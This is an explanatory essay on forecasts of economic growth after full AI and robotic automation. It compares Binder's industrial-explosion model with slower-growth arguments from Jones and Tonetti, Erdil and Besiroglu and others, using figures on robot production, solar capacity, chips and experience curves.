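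Machinery and metal production double within months, but energy takes years because the power system contains much more capital. Suppose an economy can spare 100 units of new capital a year. If its machinery plants contain 20 units in total, it can build a second set in about ten weeks. If its power system contains 300 units, building a second one takes three years. The planner does better by building the machinery plants first, because they increase the amount of capital the economy can spare. Economists call this the turnpike theorem. Over a long enough period, the quickest way to get more of any product is to expand the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the product near the end, much as a driver goes out of the way to use a highway.

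Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for parts would not help much. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops and hospitals that a fast-growing industry would not need. When Binder let the planner demolish them and reuse the parts, energy doubled at most a few months sooner. People are using most of these assets, and few of the parts would be useful in a factory.

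The model assumes a planner who knows the future and wastes nothing, so its estimate is a best case. Real investors might move their money slowly, and the first automated building sites would probably be slow. But companies would probably have shifted toward robots and capital goods before automation was complete, which would shorten the transition. Binder leaves out both the delays and the early shift. The model starts from the US economy, and a country with more heavy industry for its size would presumably have less to rebuild.

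In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder describes how the early years might look. Investors outbid one another for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods rise at first. Idle factories reopen, and more people may work in industry while the boom lasts. Anyone following prices or job advertisements would notice these changes well before energy output doubled, though they would look like prosperity.

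### Savings and construction lags

The table above assumes that people consume no more than they do today, even as output grows many times over. By the second year, the planner is reinvesting more than 60 percent of output, and by the fourth, nearly 90 percent. Binder doubts that any real economy would do this, so he also limits the savings rate, the share of output that goes into investment. He does not try to predict that rate, because an arms race could push it very high, while attractive new consumer goods, or a fear that there will be no future to save for, could push it down.

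With factories running around the clock and no construction lags, energy output doubles in just under six years if the economy saves 20 percent, 3.8 years if it saves 30 percent and 2.6 years if it saves 50 percent. Saving more than about 70 percent makes no difference, because the plants that make machines and materials are already expanding as fast as they can.

Lags matter about as much as savings. Each cell in the next table gives the years until energy output doubles and then quadruples, again assuming factories run around the clock.

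| Savings rate | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| As high as useful | 2.4, then 3.8 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.6, then 7.8 |
| 50 percent | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30 percent | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then more than 10 |

Binder considers an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic and concludes that the first doubling would take four to five years. At a 50 percent savings rate with a half-year lag, the second doubling would take 2.3 years, a little over half as long as the first.

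That conclusion depends on people saving far more than Americans do now. At a savings rate of 20 percent, close to the present rate of investment, the economy in the model takes almost six years even without a lag. A half-year lag adds about a year and a half in the other cases, so seven years would be a better guess for a country that kept saving at that rate. But once automation was under way, returns on investment would be much higher than today, and savings would probably rise.

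In the model, saving 60 to 80 percent lowers a country's consumption for only a few years. After that, it consumes more than countries that save little, because its economy is so much larger. Binder also calculates that an economy with the ideal mix could consume half its output while both output and consumption doubled every 20 months.

### How fast the parts are growing now

None of this has begun at the scale of the whole economy, but some of the parts are already growing quickly. The table shows how long each would take to double at its most recent growth rate.

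| What is growing | Latest figures | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots made per year | 16,000 in 2025, over 50,000 expected in 2026 | 7 months |
| Four-legged robots made per year | 81,000 in 2025 | 10 months |
| Industrial robots installed per year | over 600,000 in 2025, up 11 percent | 6.6 years |
| Industrial robots in use | 5 million in 2025, up 9 percent | 8 years |
| Solar capacity in place | 2.4 TW at the end of 2025, up 27 percent | 2.9 years |
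| World electricity demand | up about 3 percent in 2025 | 23 years |

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing fastest. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts them at over 22,000 for the first half of the year. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a lower figure of 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier, which is a doubling time of just over six months. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

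Few of these robots make anything. According to IDC (2026), a market research firm, more than 85 percent of deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint Research estimated that 13 percent were in manufacturing and 5 percent in warehouses and logistics in the first half of 2026. That would be about 4,000 robots worldwide. IDC expects shipments to pass 510,000 in 2030. To reach that from 50,000 in 2026, shipments would have to double about every 14 months, half as fast as now.

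Most factory robots are mechanical arms and similar machines, and their growth is much slower. The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026), so half a year of extra humanoid production is negligible by comparison. The federation expects yearly installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, which would lengthen the doubling time for installations to ten years.

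Solar power has been doubling about every three years. The world added 511 GW of solar capacity in 2025, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures in pv magazine Australia's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026). Solar generation grew at the same pace. It rose by 600 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 2,800, more than double the 2022 amount, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

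In 2026, however, installations are falling for the first time in over a decade. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA, which counts capacity differently, expects 547 GW of new panels this year, after 634 GW in 2025. If the other agency's count fell by the same 14 percent, the doubling time of solar capacity would lengthen to about four years. The IEA expects additions to recover only to 632 GW by 2030. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) describes the IEA's forecast of 3.6 TW of new solar power between 2026 and 2031, an average of 600 GW a year. At that constant rate, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

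This slowdown comes from the market for electricity. China now makes solar and wind producers sell at market prices, which are much lower than what they used to get, and Øvrebø adds that solar plants in several large markets have to switch off for more and more hours to avoid overloading the grid. Factories that were short of power would buy what those plants can't sell. The present figures therefore reflect demand for power, and panel makers could probably grow faster if demand were higher.

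They would have to grow much faster to match Binder's model. World electricity demand rose by only about 3 percent in 2025, even with new demand from data centers and electric vehicles, according to IEA figures in TaiyangNews' *IEA*. Solar panels supplied a little over 8 percent of the world's electricity that year, so the total was roughly 34,000 terawatt-hours. Doubling that in four years with solar power alone would mean adding about 8,500 terawatt-hours a year, roughly fourteen times the solar generation added in 2025. Batteries are growing faster than solar panels. Yearly battery additions rose by around 40 percent in 2025, to 108 GW, and at that rate they double about every two years.

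### How quickly robot production could grow

If robots could suddenly do most manual work, demand for them would jump. Past emergencies give some idea of how factories might respond. Denain and Rivière collected examples for the research group Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber output went from no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, but the industry still took four years to build. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

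Applying this to robots, Denain and Rivière get doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for established types. Their range is a little optimistic for industrial arms, whose production doubles every eight years. That is a yearly growth factor of 1.09, and multiplying it by 1.4 gives a doubling time of about 20 months.

Wartime industries also grew by taking over factories, workers and steel from the rest of the economy. This can double the output of a single product in months, but not the output of a whole economy.

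Denain and Rivière then checked what would run out first. Factory space would not be much of a problem. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of a large Tesla factory, with perhaps 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The first plants would open after six to nine months in China and after two years or more in most Western countries, unless companies converted car plants.

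The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The humanoid in their calculation needs six of the planetary type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. If every one of them went into humanoids, there would be enough for 500,000 robots, about ten times the output expected for 2026. Reducers need neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of computer chips, so Denain and Rivière think a rush of demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. For a surge that begins at the end of 2027, they expect this production rate three years later:

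- 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable.
- 5 to 10 million is plausible if suppliers expand aggressively.
- More than 15 million would require unusual luck.

In Binder's round-the-clock model, 20 million robots are in use after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Binder regards this result as broadly comparable to Denain and Rivière's, and for the first few years it is. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary workers and managers run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots, so their estimate can't be used to check the later years of Binder's model, when most of the growth happens.

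Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gets a much larger number by considering the car industry. Carmakers make about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each is 135 billion kilograms of machinery. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If converted car plants were half as efficient at making robots, they could make nearly a billion a year, and Todd thinks this could happen in under five years. Without the car plants, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if production doubled every year. Starting from the 50,000 expected in 2026, it would take a little over 14 years.

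Weight is a poor measure of what a factory can make. Denain and Rivière count parts instead, and calculate that making a billion humanoids a year would take 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world now produces, or eleven doublings. Todd acknowledges that a part like this might be the bottleneck and asks people who know manufacturing to comment. His figure of a billion robots in five years looks like an upper limit on what assembly plants could do if they had all the parts they needed.

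All these growth rates still depend on human labor. The industry counts cover how many robots companies make and where they work, but not how much of the work of making them is automated, so the evidence on that is indirect. The American company Agility plans to employ 500 people at a plant meant to produce 10,000 humanoids a year. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, that is 100 hours of human work per robot, before counting anyone who makes the parts. Robotic arms already help to build other robots, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* mentions plans by Tesla and Figure AI for production lines that use robots. But Denain and Rivière note that makers of humanoids have invested little in highly automated lines, because demand has been too small to justify them. So although production doubles every seven months, the machines are not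 yet copying themselves. Most of the growth comes from people and investors outside the sector, as in the early part of Binder's equation.

### Whether advanced chips would hold everything back

Every robot also needs chips, and some readers of Binder's series expect chip factories to be the slowest part of the economy to expand. One commenter had long assumed that doubling production of the most advanced chips each year would be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, but on reflection thought this unlikely to prevent fast growth. Another doubted that any amount of spending could rapidly expand such a complex industry with such long lead times, and suggested that chip production might limit growth after the fourth doubling, if not at the first.

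The most advanced chips depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* puts ASML's output at about 65 EUV machines a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months. The essay concludes that ASML's specialized suppliers would limit growth even if AI could do all the engineering and quickly train the technicians. However, it assumes there are no humanoid robots to work in the suppliers' plants, so its conclusion doesn't directly apply to full automation.

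Binder answers that chips are a small part of the capital that a growing economy needs, and that an industry with long lead times can compensate by producing more. If λ is 0.6 per year and a chip-making machine takes 18 months to deliver, demand grows by a factor of e^(0.6 × 1.5), or about 2.5, before the machine arrives. Suppliers must start about 2.5 times as many machines as customers currently need, which is affordable when data centers account for only 0.5 percent of output.

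This works for an economy that is already growing steadily, because the orders were placed a year and a half ago. During the transition there are no such earlier orders, so the first additional machines would arrive after 12 to 18 months at best, and only if ASML's own suppliers had expanded as well. Binder's 71 sectors would not show this delay because advanced chips are a small part of a larger electronics sector. Binder says his results for the transition make him skeptical of a chip bottleneck, but he also says he has not studied it in detail and could have missed it for this reason.

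The amount of computing each robot needs matters even more. Based on the figures in Binder's model, a server with eight AI chips can run about 30 robots around the clock, so the 20 million robots in the fourth year would need a little over 5 million chips, not counting the chips that replace office workers. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, which is within Carlsmith's range, they would need more than 500 million.

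Better data could settle much of this. Measuring how much computing power capable robots use would narrow the largest uncertainty. The order books of ASML and its suppliers would show how quickly output rises when customers will pay almost anything. One reader suggested memory chips as an example of such a shortage, and the time their makers took to respond would be a useful test. Binder's model could then treat advanced chips as a separate sector with its own lead time.

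It would also help to know how well robots run on older chips. Another reader pointed out that EUV machines may be hard to make in large numbers, while factories for less advanced chips are much easier to expand. If robots could manage with less advanced chips by using more electricity and larger data centers, a shortage of EUV machines would raise the cost of the transition more than it would delay it.

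## The case that growth would stay slow

All the doubling times so far assume full automation. Economists who expect slow growth mostly accept that machines able to do every task could multiply quickly, but they expect some tasks to need people for decades. They calculate that even a small share of such tasks would hold back the rest of the economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes this case in the most detail.

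### Weak links

Weak links are the slow tasks that hold back total output. A building firm with one bricklayer will finish about as many houses with a thousand designs as with ten.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how well tasks can replace one another. If σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like flour and eggs in a recipe. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task is enough for unlimited output. If σ is between 0 and 1, more of one task raises output for a while and then adds almost nothing.

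Suppose the building firm spends half its money on design and half on construction work, and σ is 0.5. If D and C are the amounts of design and construction work compared with today, the standard formula gives

output = 1 / (0.5/D + 0.5/C)

| Design (D) | Construction work (C) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 3.99 |

The firm can at most double its output, however productive its designers become. After that, output grows only as fast as construction work does.

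The same reasoning works for a whole economy. If s is the share of total costs that goes to some group of tasks today, and machines become infinitely productive at those tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. That would raise output by 50 percent, and then the gains would stop. Spread over ten years, that would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth.

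These results depend heavily on σ. For cognitive work, output rises 19 percent if σ is 0.3 and more than triples if σ is 0.75. Published estimates of how easily capital can replace labor mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the right value for tasks is 0.5 or lower. Their best evidence is that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Low substitution would have this effect, because it makes the price of an abundant input fall faster than its use grows.

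### How fast machines have taken over tasks

The speed of future growth then depends on how quickly the weak links disappear. Jones and Tonetti estimate this from history, using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 150 essential tasks for each sector and classify them by whether machines or people did them in each period. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

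Each year, machines took over about 2 percent of the tasks that people still did. At that pace, the share of tasks done by people would halve every 35 to 40 years, and people would still do about a tenth of them around 2060. The computer industry automated about twice as fast, at 4.2 percent a year.

Jones and Tonetti put these findings into a model in which research produces better machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research. Growth therefore speeds up, but slowly. In the January 2026 version, output per person is 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060.

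They explain the slow pace with a simpler equation:

growth of X = g × X^Φ

Here g is the initial growth rate and Φ (phi) measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates and X becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1) × g) years. With their values of 1.4 for Φ and 1.4 percent for g, that takes 178 years.

The figures for 2040 and 2060 are sensitive to the model's assumptions. A one-time rise of 25 percent in research productivity would raise the gain after 20 years from 4 percent to 22 percent. In March 2026, Jones and Tonetti published a revised version that lowers σ to 0.3 and replaces the two headline figures with two new scenarios. If automation continues as in the past, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060.

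Jones and Tonetti call even the second result slow. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). At that rate, the economy would double in a little under six years. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by then, mainly because of earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti assume.

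The estimate of past automation is the weakest part of the calculation, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledge. They find that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate was twice the true rate, that figure would fall to 0.1. It's also unclear how well the past rate predicts the future one. Engineers had to design most earlier machines for one task at a time, while a general AI system could take over many tasks at once. The rate of automation in the software industry has already risen substantially.

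### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu published a much-cited estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and calculated 0.7 points instead. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate amounts to a gain of under 1 percent, compared with about 7 percent for theirs.

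Binder objects that to get an estimate this low, one essentially has to assume that AI stays at its 2023 abilities for ten years. By August 2026, he could point out that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code and that AI systems were solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. Acemoglu's figure may have been a fair estimate of what the tools of 2023 could do, but we can't use it to predict how an economy would grow after full automation.

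### What happens if workers move

The weak-links formula assumes that people stay in their current jobs. If the building firm's designers became builders once machines did all the design, construction work would double and output would rise fourfold instead of twofold.

Erdil and Besiroglu include this shift in their 2023 review of the debate. If people still have to do a fraction f of all tasks and everyone moves to those tasks, output rises by a further factor of 1/f. The table compares the two cases, again assuming that machines are infinitely productive at everything else.

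| Tasks that still need people | σ | Gain if workers stay | Gain if workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1/3 | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 10 percent | 1/3 | 3-fold | 32-fold |
| 10 percent | 1/2 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 5 percent | 0 | none | 20-fold |

The last row is Binder's case of one task in 20.

These are upper limits because machines will not be infinitely productive. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if machines raised the amount of work done on each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. Workers also can't always move to the tasks that still need people, and few people may be able to do the last of those tasks.

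The gain also happens only once. Partial automation could bring a hundredfold increase, which is between six and seven doublings, but growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at about 0.5 percent a year. Growth would stay that slow unless machines took over those tasks too.

Most of the growth would come near the end of automation. Suppose machines take over one percent of all tasks every year, σ is 0.5 and workers move freely. Output then grows about 2 percent a year in the first decade, which is an ordinary rate. In the ninth decade, as the human share of tasks falls from 20 to 10 percent, output grows 15 percent a year. So a long period of normal growth would not show that growth will stay normal. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect inside firms,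 where better AI brings disproportionate gains once it can do several consecutive steps.

### Whether industry could grow without the rest of the economy

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that may need people for decades, including comforting a patient with dementia, teaching kindergarten, playing professional sports, rewiring an old building and negotiating a delicate business deal. The first three matter a lot for GDP, but a steel mill can run without them.

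*The economy is a graph, not a pipeline*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, uses this difference to dispute the claim that automating a share X of the economy can raise output by a factor of at most 1/(1 − X), which is the weak-links formula with σ at 0.5. The post argues that this claim treats the economy as one production line in which every part has to grow together, whereas a group of industries that mostly supply one another could grow without the others. Automated mines and factories need electricity, raw materials and chips, but their robots don't need health care or schools. During the Industrial Revolution, too, factories grew far faster than farms.

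One commenter doubts that such a group could separate from the rest of the economy, arguing that almost every product is within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire, so a self-contained industry would have to include most of what a large country makes. The post's author agrees that the group would be very big, though much smaller than today's economy, and concedes that the 1/(1 − X) limit would hold until enough of the supply chains closed.

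The commenter's point is a good reason to doubt a small robot colony in the desert. It's less of a problem for Binder's calculation, which already includes every supplier that industry needs. But he assumes machines can do the work in all those sectors. If steelmaking, mining or chipmaking had one task that only people could do, that task would be a weak link in industry itself.

Engineers could remove some of these links by changing the product. For example, people still install the bundles of flexible wire in cars because robots handle soft materials badly. The post's author, a manufacturing engineer, notes that electric car makers already replace some of the wires with rigid metal conductors, which machines can stack and bolt.

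### Nine objections from 2023

Erdil and Besiroglu's review is still the most complete list of reasons to expect slow growth. They define explosive growth as 30 percent a year, or doubling every 2.6 years. They then judge how likely each objection is to prevent it.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | The gains from allowing it are enormous | Unlikely |
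| Land, energy or other inputs will run short | There is room for about a hundredfold expansion | Unlikely |
| Some tasks will take very long to automate | The last tasks bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
| AI will be too unreliable to use unsupervised | Supervision would limit only some tasks | Unlikely |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Past errors in GDP have been small | Unlikely |
| Research will be harder than expected | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
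| People will prefer human-made goods and services | The preference would have to cover much of the economy | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labor in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits production | The limits are far above present use | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu think no single objection is likely to succeed, but they conclude that explosive growth this century is only about as likely as not, even if AI that can replace human workers arrives. If nine independent objections each had an 8 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that none succeeded would be only 47 percent. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect the objections to succeed or fail together to some extent, because many depend on σ or on how good AI is at getting around obstacles.

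Economists often argue that AI won't bring explosive growth because earlier technologies didn't. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy grants that growth has sometimes accelerated and has reached double digits in fast-developing Asian countries. But he points out that electricity, cars and computers all transformed daily life without bringing explosive growth. Besiroglu and Erdil reply in their review that none of these technologies let an economy manufacture its own workers. Their reply seems right for AI that can do nearly all work, but earlier technologies are probably the better guide to AI that can do only half of it.

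### Regulation and permits

Governments could slow growth by banning AI from some kinds of work, limiting the training of large systems or refusing permits for factories and power plants. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also describe how Britain tried to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

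Binder adds that an automated industry could start almost anywhere. If one country refuses it, another can accept it and become far richer and stronger. With a one-year doubling time, a country that waits ten years would face a rival whose industry had grown a thousandfold.

Both replies show that stopping the growth everywhere and forever would be hard. They do much less to rule out a delay of several years, which Binder expects and which could matter a lot to people trying to prepare. His fastest estimates also assume that regulation does not slow construction.

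### Mines and plants that take years

Binder's first model includes construction lags, but its average lag may be too short for mines. Companies usually take a decade or more to find and study a deposit, and then more than four years to plan the mine, get permits and build it.

Industry could first expand existing mines while starting many new ones. If mines take four years to open and demand doubles every year, companies would have to start 16 times as many as they need at the time. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so starting several times as many would be manageable, but 16 times as many would be a substantial burden. Growth that fast would probably also require mines that open sooner.

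Erdil and Besiroglu look for a precedent in China, where output has grown 10 percent a year for long periods and about 15 percent in the best years. Explosive growth would need twice that best rate, which they don't consider far-fetched for an economy with AI to help it expand. They also use history to make a rough estimate of the chance that a new obstacle to faster growth would appear. Growth has become about 30 times faster since early farming, and in that time one new obstacle appeared, the limited growth of population. At that rate, there is a 40 percent chance that another would appear before growth became ten times faster. They think the true chance is a good deal lower, since they looked for such an obstacle and did not find a convincing one.

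### Consumers who don't want more

If factories exist to serve consumers, output should level off once people have what they want. Hardly anyone wants a new car every other day, for example. People may also go on paying for human service when a machine could do the job. Fans still watch human chess players, though computers play better. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, which for years has had access to machines that could replace its baristas.

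Demand for ordinary goods has more room to grow than it seems to in a rich country. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is over three doublings, which would take only three or four years if output doubled every year.

After that, growth would need customers other than households. A factory that makes machines for other factories doesn't depend on how many cars people want. In Imas and Trammell's *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), one speaker points out that machines have no preference for human service, so an economy of machines could keep growing while the part that serves people became a shrinking share. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise note that a preference for human service could hold down GDP while energy use, chip production and military strength grew explosively.

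Consumer demand would not physically limit a self-replicating robotic industry, but somebody would still have to choose to keep reinvesting. Binder thinks companies and countries would do so to avoid falling behind their rivals. If he is wrong, growth could slow after a few doublings even though it could physically continue.

### Physical trial and error

AI systems can practice mathematics or programming millions of times a day, but a robot practicing a physical task has to wait for slow steps, such as glue drying. Davidson and Hadshar partly accept this objection in Forethought's note, where they expect industrial growth to start later than rapid improvement in AI software and to proceed more slowly.

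Learning takes time in factories because it can take many parts to tell whether a change helped. The engineer's LessWrong post gives the example of a process that works 99.99 percent of the time. A good change might raise that to 99.995 percent, and a bad engineer might not be able to tell whether it helped. In 100,000 parts, the first process produces about ten failures and the second about five. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster still needs those 100,000 parts, although many factories could test the change at the same time and share the results.

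Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow progress in robotics one of the more convincing reasons to doubt explosive growth. They think that even in a slow case, full automation would come 30 to 40 years after AI's first clear effects on the economy. Binder replies that the hardware already works. Factory arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build underwater and perform surgery. These machines lacked a cheap and competent operator.

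That is good evidence that robots could do many skilled jobs, but not that they could do all of them reliably. Trial and error therefore seems more likely to delay full automation than to slow growth afterwards, since copying existing methods in new factories requires less learning.

### Where the two sides part

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder writes that the usual forecast of slow growth "is implicitly a prediction that full automation will not happen." That description fits many economists. A professor of economics, commenting on the LessWrong essay *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, reports that colleagues typically tacitly assume AI will always be an ordinary tool.

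This criticism is less fair to Jones and Tonetti, who make their assumptions about automation explicit. In one of their January scenarios, machines eventually take over every task and growth explodes. For the first 75 years, however, growth follows almost the same path as in a scenario where some tasks always need people. They forecast that full automation will come late, not that it will never come.

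Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth in a wide range of economic models, even if people still did all the research.

Binder's claim also leaves out saving. In the January model, investment is always 20 percent of output. Suppose machines did all the work, each dollar of yearly output still took three dollars of capital, and 5 percent of capital wore out each year. Without improvements in the machines, output would then grow only 1.7 percent a year if 20 percent of it were invested, compared with 28 percent if all of it were. Growth could therefore stay slow even after full automation if people chose to consume most of what the machines made.

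Most of the disagreement is still about timing. Jones and Tonetti project the past century's gradual automation into the future, while Binder asks what happens once automation is complete. Both could be right if decades of modest growth are followed by doublings every year or two. In that case, people watching GDP would get little warning of the change.

### When full automation might arrive

Informed estimates of when AI will be able to do most human work differ by decades. In August 2026, Binder wrote that nobody knows whether AI able to do people's cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Bayesian Investor's forecast of at least 30 percent growth by 2040 implies that machines will do most work by then. A 2025 podcast episode with Erdil and Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which implies a date around 2055. The last weak links disappear around 2060 in Jones and Tonetti's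 fast scenario, and well after 2075 in their scenario based on past trends.

Some of these dates are for AI that can do any job at a computer, and others are for machines that can do everything. Binder expects little delay between the two, because an AI that can do every remote job should also be able to operate a robot. Jones and Tonetti's data suggest a much longer delay.

Recent progress in programming and mathematics supports the earlier dates for cognitive work. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, one speaker says AI is spreading extremely fast and has so far not hit the expected roadblocks. There is much less evidence about physical work, and few humanoid robots do factory work yet.

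## How much new technology could shorten the doubling time

All the doubling times so far assume production methods that people already use or once used. Binder expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings, because by then AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and would be redesigning production. To estimate how much faster growth could get, Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate from how quickly manufactured goods have become cheaper in the past, while Binder calculates from physics how little energy it could take to build a power system.

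### Experience curves

An experience curve describes how the cost of making a thing falls each time the total number ever made doubles. Theodore Wright proposed such a rule, often called Wright's law, for aircraft in 1936. On the most commonly cited curve, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 percent. Three doublings roughly halve the cost, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51.

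If robots and factories cost half as much to make, the same industry can make twice as many of them in a year, so its growth rate λ doubles. Suppose it takes k doublings of production to halve the cost. After n doublings,

doubling time = starting doubling time × 2^(−n/k)

Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy experience curve for robots. In their note for Forethought, they collect estimates for other industries instead.

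| Industry | Doublings of production that halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| The whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |

They expect from these that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. Three of the rows go up to ten, so five is not a very cautious upper end. The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy also come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the returns to research effort. Using them for factory output assumes that research grows in step with production, which seems plausible if AI does both.

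### From 100,000 robots to the limit of sunlight

Davidson and Hadshar then estimate in three steps how fast robots would be doubling by the time there were as many as the Earth could support.

1. They start with a doubling time of about one year.
2. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when they wrote the note in 2025. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If 5 percent of it powered robots that used 100 watts each, like a human body, there would be enough for 10^14 robots, or a hundred trillion. The number of robots could therefore grow a billionfold, which takes 30 doublings.
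3. They apply the experience curves. At five doublings per halving, the doubling time falls about 60-fold, to six days. At three, it falls a thousandfold, to about nine hours. At one, it falls a billionfold, to less than a second.

Davidson and Hadshar base their limit of days or weeks on how quickly animals breed. They use the calculation that gives a doubling time of less than a second only to argue that robots could reach that limit before running out of sunlight.

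### Starting from the industry that already exists

The calculation changes a lot if it starts from the world's energy use instead of its humanoid robots. The world uses about 18 TW. Covering all land with the solar panels Binder designs would supply about 6 PW, 330 times as much, or 8.4 doublings. The table applies the same experience curves to both starting points, again with a first doubling time of one year.

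| Doublings that halve the cost | Final doubling time, starting from 100,000 robots | Final doubling time, starting from world energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 1 day |
| 3 | 9 hours | 7.5 weeks |
| 5 | 6 days | 16 weeks |
| 10 | 6.5 weeks | 29 weeks |

The end points are nearly the same, since 10^14 robots at 100 watts each would use 10 PW. But the starting points differ by a factor of almost two million, because 100,000 robots would use only 10 megawatts. About 21 of the 30 doublings are therefore needed just for the robot industry to reach the size of today's industry.

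Those 21 doublings would make robots much cheaper, because costs on an experience curve fall with each doubling of the total ever made. Going from 100,000 robots to 200,000 is one doubling, but for steel, one doubling means making as much as people have made in all of history. Manufacturers would learn a lot about robots during the early doublings but little new about steel, concrete or electric cable.

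Cheaper robots alone would not speed up growth much either, because robots are a small part of what a growing economy has to build. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that their calculation leaves out factories, machines and infrastructure. If one of these improved more slowly and had no substitute, it would hold back the rest.

World energy use is therefore the better starting point for industry as a whole, though newer products have more room to improve. Solar panels supplied an average of 0.32 TW in 2025. Growing from there to 6 PW takes 14 doublings, and if costs halve with every three doublings, panels would end up costing about 1/27 as much. Industry as a whole would go through 8.4 doublings and become only seven times as productive.

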